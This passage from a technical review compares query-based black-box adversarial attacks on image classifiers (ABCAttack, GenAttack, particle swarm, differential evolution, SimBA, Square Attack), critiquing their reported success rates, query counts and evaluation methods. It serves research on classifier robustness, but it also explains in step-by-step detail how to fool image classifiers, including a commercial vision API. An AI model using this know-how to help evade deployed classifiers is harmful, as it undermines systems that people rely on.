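The last column is calculated from the three before it, and it reverses one of the published comparisons. Targeted attacks use half as many queries on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST if failures are ignored, but more if failures are counted. On ImageNet, the attack used more queries in total on the 10% of images where it failed than on the 90% where it succeeded.

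### The competing attacks

Most of the ABCAttack paper's figures for other query attacks are identical to those in *They Might NOT Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced AdversarialPSO, which uses particle swarm optimisation, and SWISS, which changes large regions of a picture and then narrows them down. GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm, and ZOO estimates gradients from queries. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

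| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCAttack | 100%, 629 | 98.6%, 330 | 90.0%, 2,759 | 94.89%, 1,695 | 82.3%, 851 |
| AdversarialPSO | 96.3%, 593 | 99.6%, 1,224 | 82.0%, 2,833 | 72.57%, 1,882 | 71.97%, 6,512 |
| SWISS | 100%, 3,043 | 99.8%, 2,457 | 70.66%, 8,429 | 19.41%, 20,026 | 31.93%, 45,308 |
| GenAttack | – | – | – | 94.45%, 1,801 | 98.09%, 1,360 |
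| ZOO | 100%, 384,000 | 100%, 128,000 | 88.9%, 1,280,000 | 98.9%, 384,000 | 96.8%, 128,000 |
| C&W on a substitute model | 33.3%, 4,650 | 25.3%, 4,650 | – | 26.74%, 4,650 | 5.3%, 4,650 |

AdversarialPSO needed 36 fewer queries than ABCAttack on MNIST, but that difference is too small to mean much, because ABCAttack's own average varies by about 35 queries from one run to the next. When Cao and colleagues repeated their untargeted attacks on a second set of 1,000 images, which probably overlaps heavily with the first, the average was 664 queries on MNIST and 295 on CIFAR-10.

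The larger gaps are harder to interpret because the two attacks had different limits on perturbation size. Mosli and colleagues started AdversarialPSO with a bound of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and doubled it whenever five iterations passed without progress. Their targeted CIFAR-10 perturbations have an average L2 norm of 2.93, but a perturbation within a bound of 0.05 can't exceed 2.77, so some of AdversarialPSO's successes would have counted as failures for ABCAttack. SWISS had a bound of 1.0, which doesn't limit the perturbation.

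The query counts, by contrast, are skewed in ABCAttack's favor, because AdversarialPSO uses further queries to shrink the perturbation after finding an adversarial example, while ABCAttack stops. In the targeted CIFAR-10 tests, AdversarialPSO's swarm could search for at most 300 iterations at about 13 queries each, or about 3,900 queries. Its reported average is 6,512, so at least 2,600 of those must have been used to shrink the perturbation. ABCAttack's advantage on CIFAR-10 may well be real, but these figures can't show how much of it comes from the bee colony search.

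GenAttack succeeded in 98.09% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.3% for ABCAttack. The GenAttack figure comes from Mosli's team, who ran its published code with the recommended settings. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who introduced the attack in *GenAttack*, report 96.5% in their own runs, at the same bound of 0.05 and with a median of 804 queries. They allowed 100,000 queries per image, ten times ABCAttack's budget, but the larger budget can't explain the gap. If successful attacks took 1,360 queries on average, at most 13.6% of them can have taken 10,000 or more. GenAttack must therefore have succeeded on at least 84% of its attempts within ABCAttack's budget, and probably on far more.

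Alzantot and colleagues report 100% success for targeted attacks on MNIST, again with the larger budget. The ABCAttack paper lists only the 94.45% from the rerun, which is slightly below ABCAttack's own rate.

### ZOO and the size of the perturbation

ZOO's adversarial examples are far closer to the original images than ABCAttack's. In untargeted attacks, the average L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.20 for ZOO and 1.64 for ABCAttack on CIFAR-10, and 1.50 and 4.01 on MNIST. ZOO keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after its first success, whereas ABCAttack stops as soon as it succeeds.

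Cao and colleagues say that their attack cuts ZOO's queries on MNIST "by about 609 times". That ratio relies on an estimate by Mosli and colleagues, who multiplied ZOO's 3,000 iterations by the 128 gradient estimates in each to get 384,000 queries. Each gradient estimate takes two queries, however, and when Alzantot and colleagues ran ZOO's code, they counted about 2.1 million queries for a typical targeted success on either small dataset. The ImageNet figure of 1,280,000 queries seems too high, because ZOO's untargeted run on Inception-v3 stopped after 1,500 iterations, which comes to 384,000 queries at two queries per estimate. ABCAttack uses far fewer queries than ZOO on any of these counts, but it is also solving an easier problem.

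For ImageNet, Cao's team acknowledge that ABCAttack's perturbations have a much larger L2 norm than those of ZOO or AdversarialPSO, but they give no figure. ABCAttack's starting noise alone has a norm of about 7.5 on an Inception-v3 input, while the final perturbations average 3.83 for AdversarialPSO and 1.20 for ZOO. The team say that people cannot see the difference and show six pairs of images as evidence, but they did not test this with viewers.

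Lowering α, the strength of the starting noise, from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the perturbation's average L2 norm on CIFAR-10 from 1.64 to 1.24 but raised the number of queries from 330 to 481. On MNIST, the norm fell from 4.01 to 3.35 while the number of queries nearly doubled to 1,228. With the weaker noise, ABCAttack achieves its best result against AdversarialPSO on untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, where it produces a smaller perturbation (1.24 against 1.41) with fewer queries. That perturbation is still six times as large as ZOO's.

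Colony size has a weaker effect on the perturbation. With α at 0.5, the average L2 norm grew by 0.36 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 from the smallest colony to the largest.

### The row labelled "C&W"

Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) is a white-box attack that normally needs no queries. The ABCAttack paper compares ABCAttack with "C&W that uses 4650 average queries", which could suggest that a white-box attack succeeds on only a third of MNIST images. With access to the true gradient, C&W succeeded on every image from all three datasets in the comparison by Alzantot and colleagues.

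The row describes an attack through a substitute model. The attacker starts with 150 images, has the target label them, and trains a network on those labels. Five rounds of augmentation then create new images for the target to label. If each round doubles the collection, the attacker ends up with 4,800 images, 4,650 of them new. The attacker then runs C&W on the substitute.

The attacker therefore makes these 4,650 queries only once, to build the substitute. Spread over 1,000 images, they come to fewer than five per image. The substitute attack uses by far the fewest queries per image in the table, but it usually fails. Dividing 4,650 by ABCAttack's 629 compares the queries needed for a whole campaign with those needed for one image.

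A second substitute attack, not shown in the table above, used the single-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It succeeded on 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images, three times the rate of C&W with the same kind of substitute. However, its perturbation parameter was 0.4, eight times ABCAttack's bound.

The published running times are hard to compare because they come from different types of computer. ABCAttack averaged 0.018 minutes per MNIST image on a desktop, and AdversarialPSO averaged 0.068 minutes on a laptop.

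### How input size changes the ImageNet result

Cao and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with images of 299 by 299 pixels and again with images of 224 by 224. They also attacked two VGG networks and a MobileNet, all at 224 by 224, and tested every attack with a second budget of 50,000 queries.

| Target | Budget of 30,000 | Budget of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, 299 pixels | 90.0%, 2,759 | 92.0%, 2,971 |
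| Inception-v3, 224 pixels | 98.4%, 899 | 98.4%, 899 |
| VGG-16 | 99.6%, 1,839 | 99.8%, 1,901 |
| VGG-19 | 99.0%, 1,501 | 99.6%, 1,698 |
| MobileNet | 100%, 568 | 100%, 568 |

Shrinking the input cut the average number of queries by two thirds and the failures from 50 images to 8. With 500 images, a drop in failures that large would hardly ever occur by chance. It is also slightly larger than the eight-percentage-point gap between ABCAttack and AdversarialPSO on ImageNet. A published success rate for "Inception-v3" is therefore hard to interpret without the input size.

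The paper doesn't explain the difference. The smaller image has 44% fewer values to search over, which may help the attack. Inception-v3 is also designed for 299-pixel images, so it may be less confident in its labels on smaller ones and easier to fool. The number of values can't be the only cause, because VGG-16 takes inputs of the same size and needed twice as many queries as the 224-pixel Inception-v3.

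Raising the budget by two thirds helped very little, and the attack still failed on a few images after 70,000 queries. Even the small gain may not come from the extra queries. The MobileNet row and the 224-pixel Inception-v3 row are identical under both budgets, including the running times. ABCAttack is random and adjusts its search to the budget, so rerunning every image would almost certainly have produced different averages. Cao's team probably reran only the images that had failed.

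The figures for 299-pixel Inception-v3 fit this reading. The ten additional successes, from 450 to 460, added about 125,000 queries to the total, or 12,500 each. If all ten images had needed more than 30,000 queries, they would have added at least 300,000, so some must have succeeded within the original budget on a second try. An evaluator looking for the worst case might therefore do better to restart failed attacks than to prolong them.

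Several of the ImageNet baselines attack an image without querying the classifier about it. One of them, a universal perturbation, adds the same pattern to every image and fooled VGG-16 on 78.3% of them. ABCAttack succeeded on 99.6%, but needed an average of 1,839 queries per success.

### Other small networks

On MNIST, the results varied widely with the model attacked. With the usual bound, untargeted attacks averaged 184 queries on an LSTM (a recurrent network), 291 on LeNet-5 (an early convolutional network), and 629 on the main target model. Targeted attacks succeeded 98.5% of the time on the LSTM and 80.3% on another convolutional network.

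Cao and colleagues also trained eight residual networks for CIFAR-10, with 20 to 110 layers and accuracies between 90.6% and 92.9%. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 98.8% to 99.6% of images and took an average of 136 to 202 queries. Depth made no consistent difference. All eight networks took fewer queries to attack than the main CIFAR-10 target, which is much less accurate, so a more accurate classifier is not necessarily harder to attack.

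Four more tests use architectures that Mosli and colleagues had already attacked. The gap in average queries was widest on a capsule network for CIFAR-10, where ABCAttack used 164 and AdversarialPSO used 2,052. However, each team trained its own copies of the networks, and the copies differ. The residual network, for example, had an accuracy of 90.61% in one paper and 85.71% in the other.

### Which labels the attack produces

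The wrong labels produced by untargeted attacks follow clear patterns. Cao and colleagues attacked 100 images of each class. Classifiers often labeled altered fours as nines and altered threes as fives, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, they confused cats and dogs in the same way. The most common wrong labels overall were "3" and "cat".

The pattern is sometimes asymmetrical. The attack made the classifier label 81 of 100 sixes as fives, but only six fives as sixes. The paper suggests that a handwritten five looks more like a three than a six, so the attack reaches the label "three" first.

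The targeted tests also showed differences between classes. Cao's team attacked 12 images per class, targeting every possible wrong label, and found that pictures of cars and trucks were the hardest to push into another CIFAR-10 class. On MNIST, zero was the label that took the most queries to reach. They took these results as a sign that the networks have learned real features of each class. The mix of classes in a test set therefore affects measured robustness. The success rates for individual pairs of classes are rough, since each is based on only 12 attacks.

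### Review and later reception

The journal *Entropy* received the paper on 16 February 2022 and published it 27 days later, along with the reports of two anonymous reviewers. The first reviewer did not understand the paper's purpose and asked for real-world examples. Cao and colleagues gave bank-card readers and traffic-sign recognition as examples. The reviewer also asked for running times of the competing attacks, measured on the team's own computers. The revised paper has new times for ImageNet, but AdversarialPSO's success rate and query count still exactly match the 2019 figures. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce those figures because the search is random.

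The authors added the runs with 50,000 queries because the second reviewer objected that the ImageNet experiments used a single query budget. A smaller budget would have been more useful to an evaluator, since the paper never states how many images the attack fools within, say, 1,000 queries. At the same reviewer's request, the authors also added a discussion of the settings and a table of the results on defended models, and mentioned the bee colony algorithm in the title. They added MobileNet as a target too, though their reply calls it version 2 and the published table calls it version 3. Neither reviewer asked them to run the competing attacks within the same bounds and budgets, or to release the code.

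Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no later paper that reruns, extends or criticises ABCAttack, although a citation index might list some. They found one discussion, an undated blog post by Gracie called *Swarm Intelligence as a Weapon*, which repeats the published success rates without testing them. Gracie argues that the scout stage makes ABCAttack less likely than a particle swarm to get stuck. That is plausible, but neither the post nor the original paper compares the attack with and without restarts. Gracie also quotes a success rate of 96.9% on ImageNet for the 2020 version of AdversarialPSO, well above the 82.0% in the ABCAttack paper's table.

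In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) tested an evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not the bee colony algorithm. They say the effect of optimiser choice on score-based attacks is under-explored.

ABCAttack's published results are also hard to compare with existing benchmark results. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, uses an L-infinity bound of 0.03 and a budget of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All of ABCAttack's results for undefended models on those datasets use a bound of 0.05, and its smallest query budget on ImageNet is three times as large as the benchmark's.

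## Genetic, swarm and other population-based attacks

ABCAttack makes each new image by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to an existing image. Several other attacks, most of them from 2017 to 2022, also keep a population of altered images and rank them by score. They differ in how many images they keep, how they combine them, and how many numbers they use to describe a perturbation.

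### GenAttack: mixing two parents

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by letting good solutions have more offspring than poor ones. GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, keeps only six pictures. Each starts as the original plus uniform noise across the whole perturbation bound, twice the width of ABCAttack's starting noise. The attack then repeats five steps:

1. It scores each picture by log p_t − log(1 − p_t), where p_t is the probability of the target class.
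2. It copies the best picture unchanged into the next generation.
3. For each of the other five places, it draws two parents at random, favouring higher scores.
4. It builds a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other, a step called crossover.
5. It adds random noise to some of the child's values, a step called mutation, and clips the result to the bound.

In small images, 5% of the values mutate, or about 154 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Crossover only recombines the parents' values, so every new value comes from mutation.

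GenAttack's published crossover formula favors the worse parent when both scores are negative, which they are as long as the target's probability is below one half. The first parent supplies a share of the child's values equal to its score divided by the sum of both scores. If the parents score −2 and −6, the better one supplies only 25% of the values. Reimplementations should use positive weights instead.

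On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded in all 100 targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at a bound of 0.05, with a median of 11,081 queries and a budget of one million. In these runs, GenAttack cut both the share of values it mutated and the size of the noise by 10% whenever the best score had stalled for 100 generations, down to a fixed minimum. Alzantot's team found that this worked better than a constant mutation rate. AdversarialPSO instead doubles its steps after a stall, while ABCAttack discards the stalled candidates. The three papers don't compare these responses with one another.

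### AdversarialPSO: moving towards good positions

Particle swarm optimisation began as a model of how flocks of birds look for food. Each candidate, or particle, has a position x and a velocity v, and remembers the best position it has visited, p_i. The whole swarm shares the best position that any particle has found, p_g. The update is

v_new = w × v + c1 × r1 × (p_g − x) + c2 × r2 × (p_i − x)

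x_new = x + v_new

where w, c1 and c2 are fixed weights and r1 and r2 are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle has changed a pixel value by 0.02, its own best position has a change of 0.03, and the swarm's best has −0.01. With a velocity of 0.01, w and both random numbers at 0.5, and the CIFAR-10 weights of 2.0 for the swarm and 0.5 for the particle, the new velocity is 0.005 − 0.03 + 0.0025 = −0.0225.

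A standard particle swarm adds the velocity computed for each pixel to that pixel's value. Mosli and colleagues use only the velocity's sign, and lower the value by a random fraction of a separate step size. In every round, their attack also tests the swarm's average position, and returns one particle to the original picture to take a single step towards the swarm's best position.

Mosli's team let AdversarialPSO double its perturbation bound in the main runs but kept the bound fixed in a smaller test on 100 CIFAR-10 images. With ten particles and a bound of 0.15, the attack succeeded on 63% of the images after an average of 215 queries. With 100 particles, it succeeded on 96% with 1,618 queries. When the bound was 0.075, the larger swarm succeeded on 83% with 2,764 queries. ABCAttack's 98.6% success rate at the tighter bound of 0.05 looks clearly better, although Mosli's team had switched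 off all of AdversarialPSO's extra features for the fixed-bound test.

The AdversarialPSO paper reports that its attack uses fewer queries than GenAttack, produces better-quality images, or both. However, it compares untargeted runs of AdversarialPSO with GenAttack, which aims for a chosen label. When both attacks aimed for a chosen label on CIFAR-10, GenAttack succeeded far more often and used about a fifth as many queries. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* also tested a particle swarm and found that estimating the gradient worked better.

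### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution keeps a population and makes each new candidate from three others:

new = x_a + F × (x_b − x_c)

The new candidate replaces its parent only if it scores better. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to perturbations that change a single pixel. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. They used 400 candidates, F = 0.5 and at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries per attack. (Their printed formula adds x_b and x_c, presumably a misprint.)

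The pixel may take any colour, so there is no useful L-infinity bound. On correctly classified pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 test set, untargeted attacks succeeded 22.6% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the network. The better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from a modified version of the dataset with added noise, and include pictures the networks already misclassified. On ImageNet, changing one pixel caused the older network AlexNet to misclassify 16% of 150 pictures, after an average of 25,600 queries.

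Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random guessing on the modified CIFAR-10 set. On the VGG16 network, guessing succeeded on 15.6% of pictures and differential evolution on 63.5%. The two methods may not have had the same number of evaluations, though, because they report 80,000 for each method in one sentence and 100 random guesses per picture in another. With 80,000 guesses, each of the 1,024 pixels would get about 78 random colours, which would make a fourfold improvement from a better search hard to explain.

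*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) spreads the change over five pixels and rewards smaller changes. The average change per colour channel was 19 levels out of 255, compared with 123 to 158 when only one pixel was changed. DEceit, by Ghosh and colleagues, uses differential evolution to find one pattern, limited to a chosen number of pixels, that fools a classifier on many pictures.

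### Searching over fewer numbers

On ImageNet, GenAttack searches over a grid of 96 by 96 cells with three colour values each, or 27,648 values, instead of the image's 268,203 pixel values. It then stretches the grid to full size, blending neighbouring cells. Together with the shrinking mutation settings, this cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081. Alzantot's team changed both at once, so the saving from the grid alone is unknown.

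A coarse grid helps if neighbouring pixels tend to push the score in the same direction. Each cell covers about 9.7 pixel values. If a logit had the same slope for every value in a cell, random changes to whole cells would shift it about 3.1 times as far as random changes to single values, because fewer of the effects would cancel. If neighbouring slopes were unrelated, the grid would not help. The grid also rules out perturbations that move pixels in the same cell in opposite directions, some of which may be needed when the bound on perturbation size is tight.

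*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) represents a perturbation as a stack of transparent circles, triangles or rectangles. Each circle takes seven numbers: two for position, one for radius, three for colour and one for transparency. A hundred circles take 700 numbers, less than a quarter of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The attack keeps only one solution. In each round it alters one shape, sometimes moves it up or down the stack, and keeps the result if the score improves. Williams and Li report higher targeted success rates than GenAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks at a bound of 0.05.

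A smaller search space saves queries only if a good share of the images in it are adversarial. The one-pixel attack has only five numbers to find, but it averages 12,400 to 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 because few single-pixel changes fool a classifier. GenAttack searches all 3,072 values of the image, and its median on the same dataset is 804 queries.

### QuEry Attack: a strong starting pattern

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) introduce QuEry Attack in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. The attack keeps a population of 70 images. It starts by adding vertical stripes to each image instead of noise. The stripes are one pixel wide and shift every colour value up or down by the maximum allowed amount. Crossover flattens two parent images into lists of values and swaps the segment between two random points. Mutation shifts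 the colours of a randomly placed square. Both the stripes and the squares come from Square Attack, which does not use a population.

QuEry Attack fooled Inception-v3 on all 200 ImageNet pictures with a median of 22 queries, using a bound of 12/255, close to ABCAttack's 0.05, and a budget of 84,000 queries. ABCAttack had a 90% success rate and an average of 2,759 queries. An average is not directly comparable to a median, but the difference is large.

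However, the attack needs 70 queries to score its first generation, so that median means the starting stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images, before any selection, crossover or mutation. Lapid and colleagues themselves stress how much the stripes contribute. At a bound of 6/255, the median rises to 276 queries, or about four generations. Square Attack's median at that bound is 263, so using a population does not visibly reduce queries on this network.

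Lapid et al.'s CIFAR-10 comparison is less reliable. Square Attack's success rate against Inception-v3 falls from 95.5% to 89.5% as the bound grows from 6/255 to 24/255. Every image allowed under the tighter bound is also allowed under the looser one, so the rate should not fall. Something may have been wrong with those runs. The table also repeats the same AdversarialPSO figures for all three target networks, although those figures come from that attack's original targets.

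### Evolution strategies and Bayesian optimisation

Covariance matrix adaptation, an evolution strategy usually known as CMA-ES, stores a description of where good solutions lie. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the centre towards the best of them. It also updates a covariance matrix, which records which values tend to change together in good candidates. For a CIFAR-10 picture the full matrix has 9.4 million entries, and for an Inception-v3 input 72 billion. The method therefore suits perturbations with short descriptions. Lapid's team mention one such attack, by Jere and colleagues, which uses CMA-ES or differential evolution to draw a visible scratch on the picture. (Natural evolution strategies, despite the similar name, use their random draws to estimate a gradient.)

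Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each query. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of all previous queries. The model predicts the loss for images the attacker hasn't submitted and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The attacker uses both to choose the next query.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) applies this close to the current image. It first makes five queries at the points expected to reveal most about the local slope. It then takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction where the loss, if it falls, is expected to fall most, and updates its model of the loss after every step. GRAPE thus does estimate a gradient, but through this model.

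GRAPE averaged 216 queries on MNIST at a bound of 0.3, and 341 on CIFAR-10 at 0.2. The next-best Bayesian method needed 719 and 1,123. GRAPE's MNIST figure is well below ABCAttack's 629 at the same bound, though the target networks may differ. Its CIFAR-10 bound is four times ABCAttack's, and Suwandi and Yin report a search space of 1,024 values, one per pixel instead of three. They compare GRAPE only with other Bayesian methods and uniform random sampling, so it is unknown how it compares with Square Attack or GenAttack. GRAPE also needs far more computation between queries, and an average MNIST attack took 94 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

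The table gives one result for each attack with its bound and budget. The rows do not form a ranking, because the tasks differ.

| Attack | Population | Test | Bound | Budget | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 6 | ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 11,081 (median) |
| AdversarialPSO, bound fixed | 100 | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.075 | not stated | 83% | 2,764 (average) |
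| One-pixel attack | 400 | ImageNet, untargeted | one pixel, any colour | about 40,000 | 16% | 25,600 (average) |
| QuEry Attack | 70 | ImageNet, untargeted | 12/255 | 84,000 | 100% | 22 (median) |
| GRAPE | none | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.2 | 4,000 | shown only as a curve | 341 (average) |

### Seven optimisers on the same pictures

Before running several optimisers on the same task, Zarzecki and Arabas checked whether it has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, even though a better one may exist elsewhere. They ran a simple local search many times on each picture. The search starts from the unaltered picture and repeatedly raises a random pixel value slightly, keeping each change unless the objective gets worse. Once the label changes, it goes back over every value it raised and looks for the smallest increase that keeps the label wrong.

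Zarzecki and Arabas found that different random seeds led to different perturbations, some better than others, and concluded that the problem has many local optima. Their paper gives the number of seeds as 1,000 in one place and 100 in another.

They are probably right about deep networks, but this experiment could give the same result on a problem with only one optimum. For example, suppose a picture has two pixel values and its label changes once their increases add up to 1. The smallest perturbation in the L2 norm is then (0.5, 0.5). A search that adjusts one value at a time can get stuck at (0.3, 0.7), because lowering either value alone restores the correct label. Another run might get stuck at (0.9, 0.1) for the same reason.

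The main experiment compared a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, three versions of differential evolution that tune their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimiser, and INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages. Each had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 generations, allowing up to 250,000 queries per attack. All used a software library's default settings. The objective was the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, minus a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for large perturbations.

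| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, bound 0.1, no penalty | CIFAR-10, bound 0.1, weight 0.1 | CIFAR-10, bound 0.2, weight 0.1 | ImageNet, bound 0.1, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.7% | 61.0% | 97.4% | 90% |
| Differential evolution | 28.6% | 59.7% | 74.0% | 80% |
| JADE | 27.3% | 50.7% | 81.8% | 80% |
| SADE | 28.6% | 37.7% | 66.2% | 80% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 40.3% | 89.6% | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 1.3% | 32.5% | 62.3% | 90% |
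| INFO | 26.0% | 26.0% | 53.3% | 50% |

At a bound of 0.01, no optimiser achieved a success rate above about 5% on CIFAR-10, and none succeeded on ImageNet. The rates are multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests test sets of 77 and 20 images. If so, the gap between 80% and 90% on ImageNet corresponds to two images.

The paper also lists when each optimiser first succeeded. It describes these figures as numbers of queries, but they are almost certainly generations. Many of the entries are exactly 1.0. If these attacks had succeeded on their first query, all seven optimisers would show perturbations of the same size, since they all start from the same uniform noise, which has a root-mean-square size of 0.058 at a bound of 0.1. Without the penalty, the successful perturbations average 0.071 for differential evolution and 0.034 for grey wolf, so both must already have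 scored their 500 starting pictures and begun to make new ones. An entry of 1.0 can therefore mean as many as 1,000 queries. Differential evolution's average of 14.9, at a bound of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, is roughly 7,500 queries.

On this reading of the column, every CIFAR-10 success without the penalty came in generation 1, whatever the optimiser and bound. The other 499 generations either found nothing or never ran, and the grey wolf figure suggests they never ran. That optimiser places each new candidate at the average of three points around its three best solutions, with random offsets that shrink to zero by the last generation. The plain average of three independent noise pictures has a size of 0.033, almost exactly what the paper reports, so generation 1 may also have been the last.

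If that is right, the no-penalty column mostly measures how often random noise fools the classifier, and the higher rates with the penalty may simply come from longer runs. With the penalty, the average size of successful perturbations stayed at 0.057 for the genetic algorithm and rose from 0.034 to 0.089 for grey wolf. These figures do not support Zarzecki and Arabas's explanation that the penalty steers the search towards smaller perturbations that still change the label.

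The columns with the penalty are more informative. The genetic algorithm does best or ties for best in all three, but it fooled the classifier on only 61% of CIFAR-10 images at a bound of 0.1 with up to 250,000 queries. ABCAttack reached 98.6% at a bound of 0.05 with up to 10,000 queries, though on a different network. Running an optimiser with a library's default settings is evidently a poor test of a classifier's robustness.

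### What the animal names add

Kenneth Sörensen's *Metaheuristics – the Metaphor Exposed* (2015) argues that a stream of optimisers named after animals and natural processes has led the field away from scientific rigour, because a new metaphor can pass for a new method. ABCAttack's guided rule illustrates the problem, since the bee metaphor obscures the rule's similarity to a standard variant of differential evolution. Both add a scaled difference between two candidates to the best one so far. The main change in ABCAttack is that the scale factor is random and may be negative.

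Despite the title of *A Black-Box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) use a genetic algorithm, with tournament selection, crossover and mutation. They leave other swarm methods to future work.

Parts of the bee colony method, such as restarts and onlookers, might still save queries. Removing one part at a time and rerunning the attack with the same budget would show whether they do. Suwandi and Yin ran this kind of test for GRAPE on MNIST. Replacing its five carefully chosen queries with random ones raised the average number of queries from 216 to 371, and going back to an older rule for choosing directions raised it to 741. Cao and colleagues report no such test of ABCAttack's restarts or onlookers.

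Any such test has to count queries, because the number of queries in a cycle or generation differs between methods. Mernik, Liu, Karaboga and colleagues (2015) address unfair comparisons based on cycles or generations in *On Clarifying Misconceptions when Comparing Variants of the Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm*. If the basic bee colony algorithm and differential evolution both keep ten candidates and run for 1,000 rounds, the bee colony algorithm uses at least 20,000 queries, while differential evolution uses about 10,000 because it has no onlookers.

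## Random search and Square Attack

Random search works on a single altered image rather than a population of them, and keeps each change only if the loss falls. Rastrigin described the method in 1963, and Javeri and colleagues counted it among the common approaches in 2026. The number of queries it needs depends mostly on which changes the attacker tries.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced SimBA in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Its simplest version picks one colour value of one pixel and raises it by 0.2. If the true class's probability doesn't fall, it tries lowering the value by 0.2, and if that also fails, it leaves the value unchanged. It never picks the same value twice, so the perturbation's L2 norm after T accepted steps is at most 0.2 × √T, which is 2 after 100 steps and 4 after 400.

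The same procedure works with any set of directions at right angles to one another. Guo's team also used cosine waves, which are smooth patterns of light and dark across the whole picture, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On a ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency waves they sampled lowered the true class's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values.

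In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the pixel version succeeded 98.6% of the time with an average of 1,665 queries, and the cosine version succeeded 97.8% of the time with an average of 1,283. In targeted attacks, the cosine version needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for the pixel version, but it failed on about 3% of pictures even after 60,000 queries. The pixel version succeeded on all of them. Attacks on some pictures apparently need fine detail that low frequencies can't supply. On CIFAR-10's small pictures, the cosine version didn't reduce the number of queries.

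Guo's team also attacked Google Cloud Vision, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 pictures. They succeeded on about 70% within 5,000 queries per picture, which cost $7.50 at the time.

SimBA never returns to a direction it has already tried, so it can't undo a change that helped early on but may do harm later. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches a fixed L2 bound. With steps of 0.2 and a bound of 5, the perturbation reaches the bound after 625 accepted steps.

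### Searching only the corners

Under an L-infinity bound, the permitted images form a box with one dimension for each pixel value. If the loss is roughly linear inside the box, it is lowest at a corner, where every value has moved up or down by the full ε. To check this, Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network and found that most values in the resulting perturbations were at +ε or −ε.

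An attacker who changes every value by either +ε or −ε only has to choose the sign. The parsimonious attack chooses it for whole blocks of values. On ImageNet it divides each colour channel into an 8-by-8 grid, which gives 192 blocks, and starts with all of them at −ε. It measures how much flipping each block to +ε would help the attack, flips the most helpful ones, and then flips back any that no longer help. Next it splits every block into four and repeats the search.

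Remeasuring every block after each flip would use too many queries, so the attack ranks the blocks by their last measured gain and remeasures only the top one. If that block still leads, the attack flips it. This shortcut always finds the best block if gains can only shrink as more blocks flip, a property known as submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that the property fails even for a model with two inputs, where raising one input gains 0.57 and then raising the other gains 1.43. An old measurement can therefore understate a block's gain. The attack still fooled Inception-v3 on 98.5% of 10,000 pictures at a bound of 0.05, with an average of 722 queries and a median of 237.

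### Square Attack, step by step

Square Attack also stays at the corners of the box, but it places each block at random instead of on a fixed grid. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a bound of 0.05, the attack starts with the vertical stripes that QuEry Attack later borrowed. For each column and each colour channel, it raises or lowers the whole column by 0.05 with equal probability. It then submits the striped image, records the margin, and stops if the label is already wrong.

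Otherwise, Square Attack draws a square. The setting p is the share of pixels to change, and it usually starts at 0.05. That is 2,509 of the 50,176 pixels, so each side of the square is √2,509 ≈ 50 pixels long. The square fits into the picture in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, and the attack picks one at random. For each colour channel, it then chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability. If it chooses "up" for red, it adds 0.10, twice the bound, to every red value in the square and clips the result.

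A red value that the stripes had lowered from its original 0.50 to 0.45 rises to 0.55. If its neighbour is already at 0.55, it rises to 0.65 and clipping returns it to 0.55. All the red values in the square end up 0.05 above their originals, except where the original was already within 0.05 of the maximum. The first square therefore erases the stripes beneath it and changes about half of the 7,500 values it covers, most of them by 0.10. The attack submits the new picture and keeps it only if the margin has fallen. Each iteration takes one query, and a later square can reverse an earlier one.

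The squares shrink as the attack goes on. With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves eight times.

| Iterations | p | Side in pixels |
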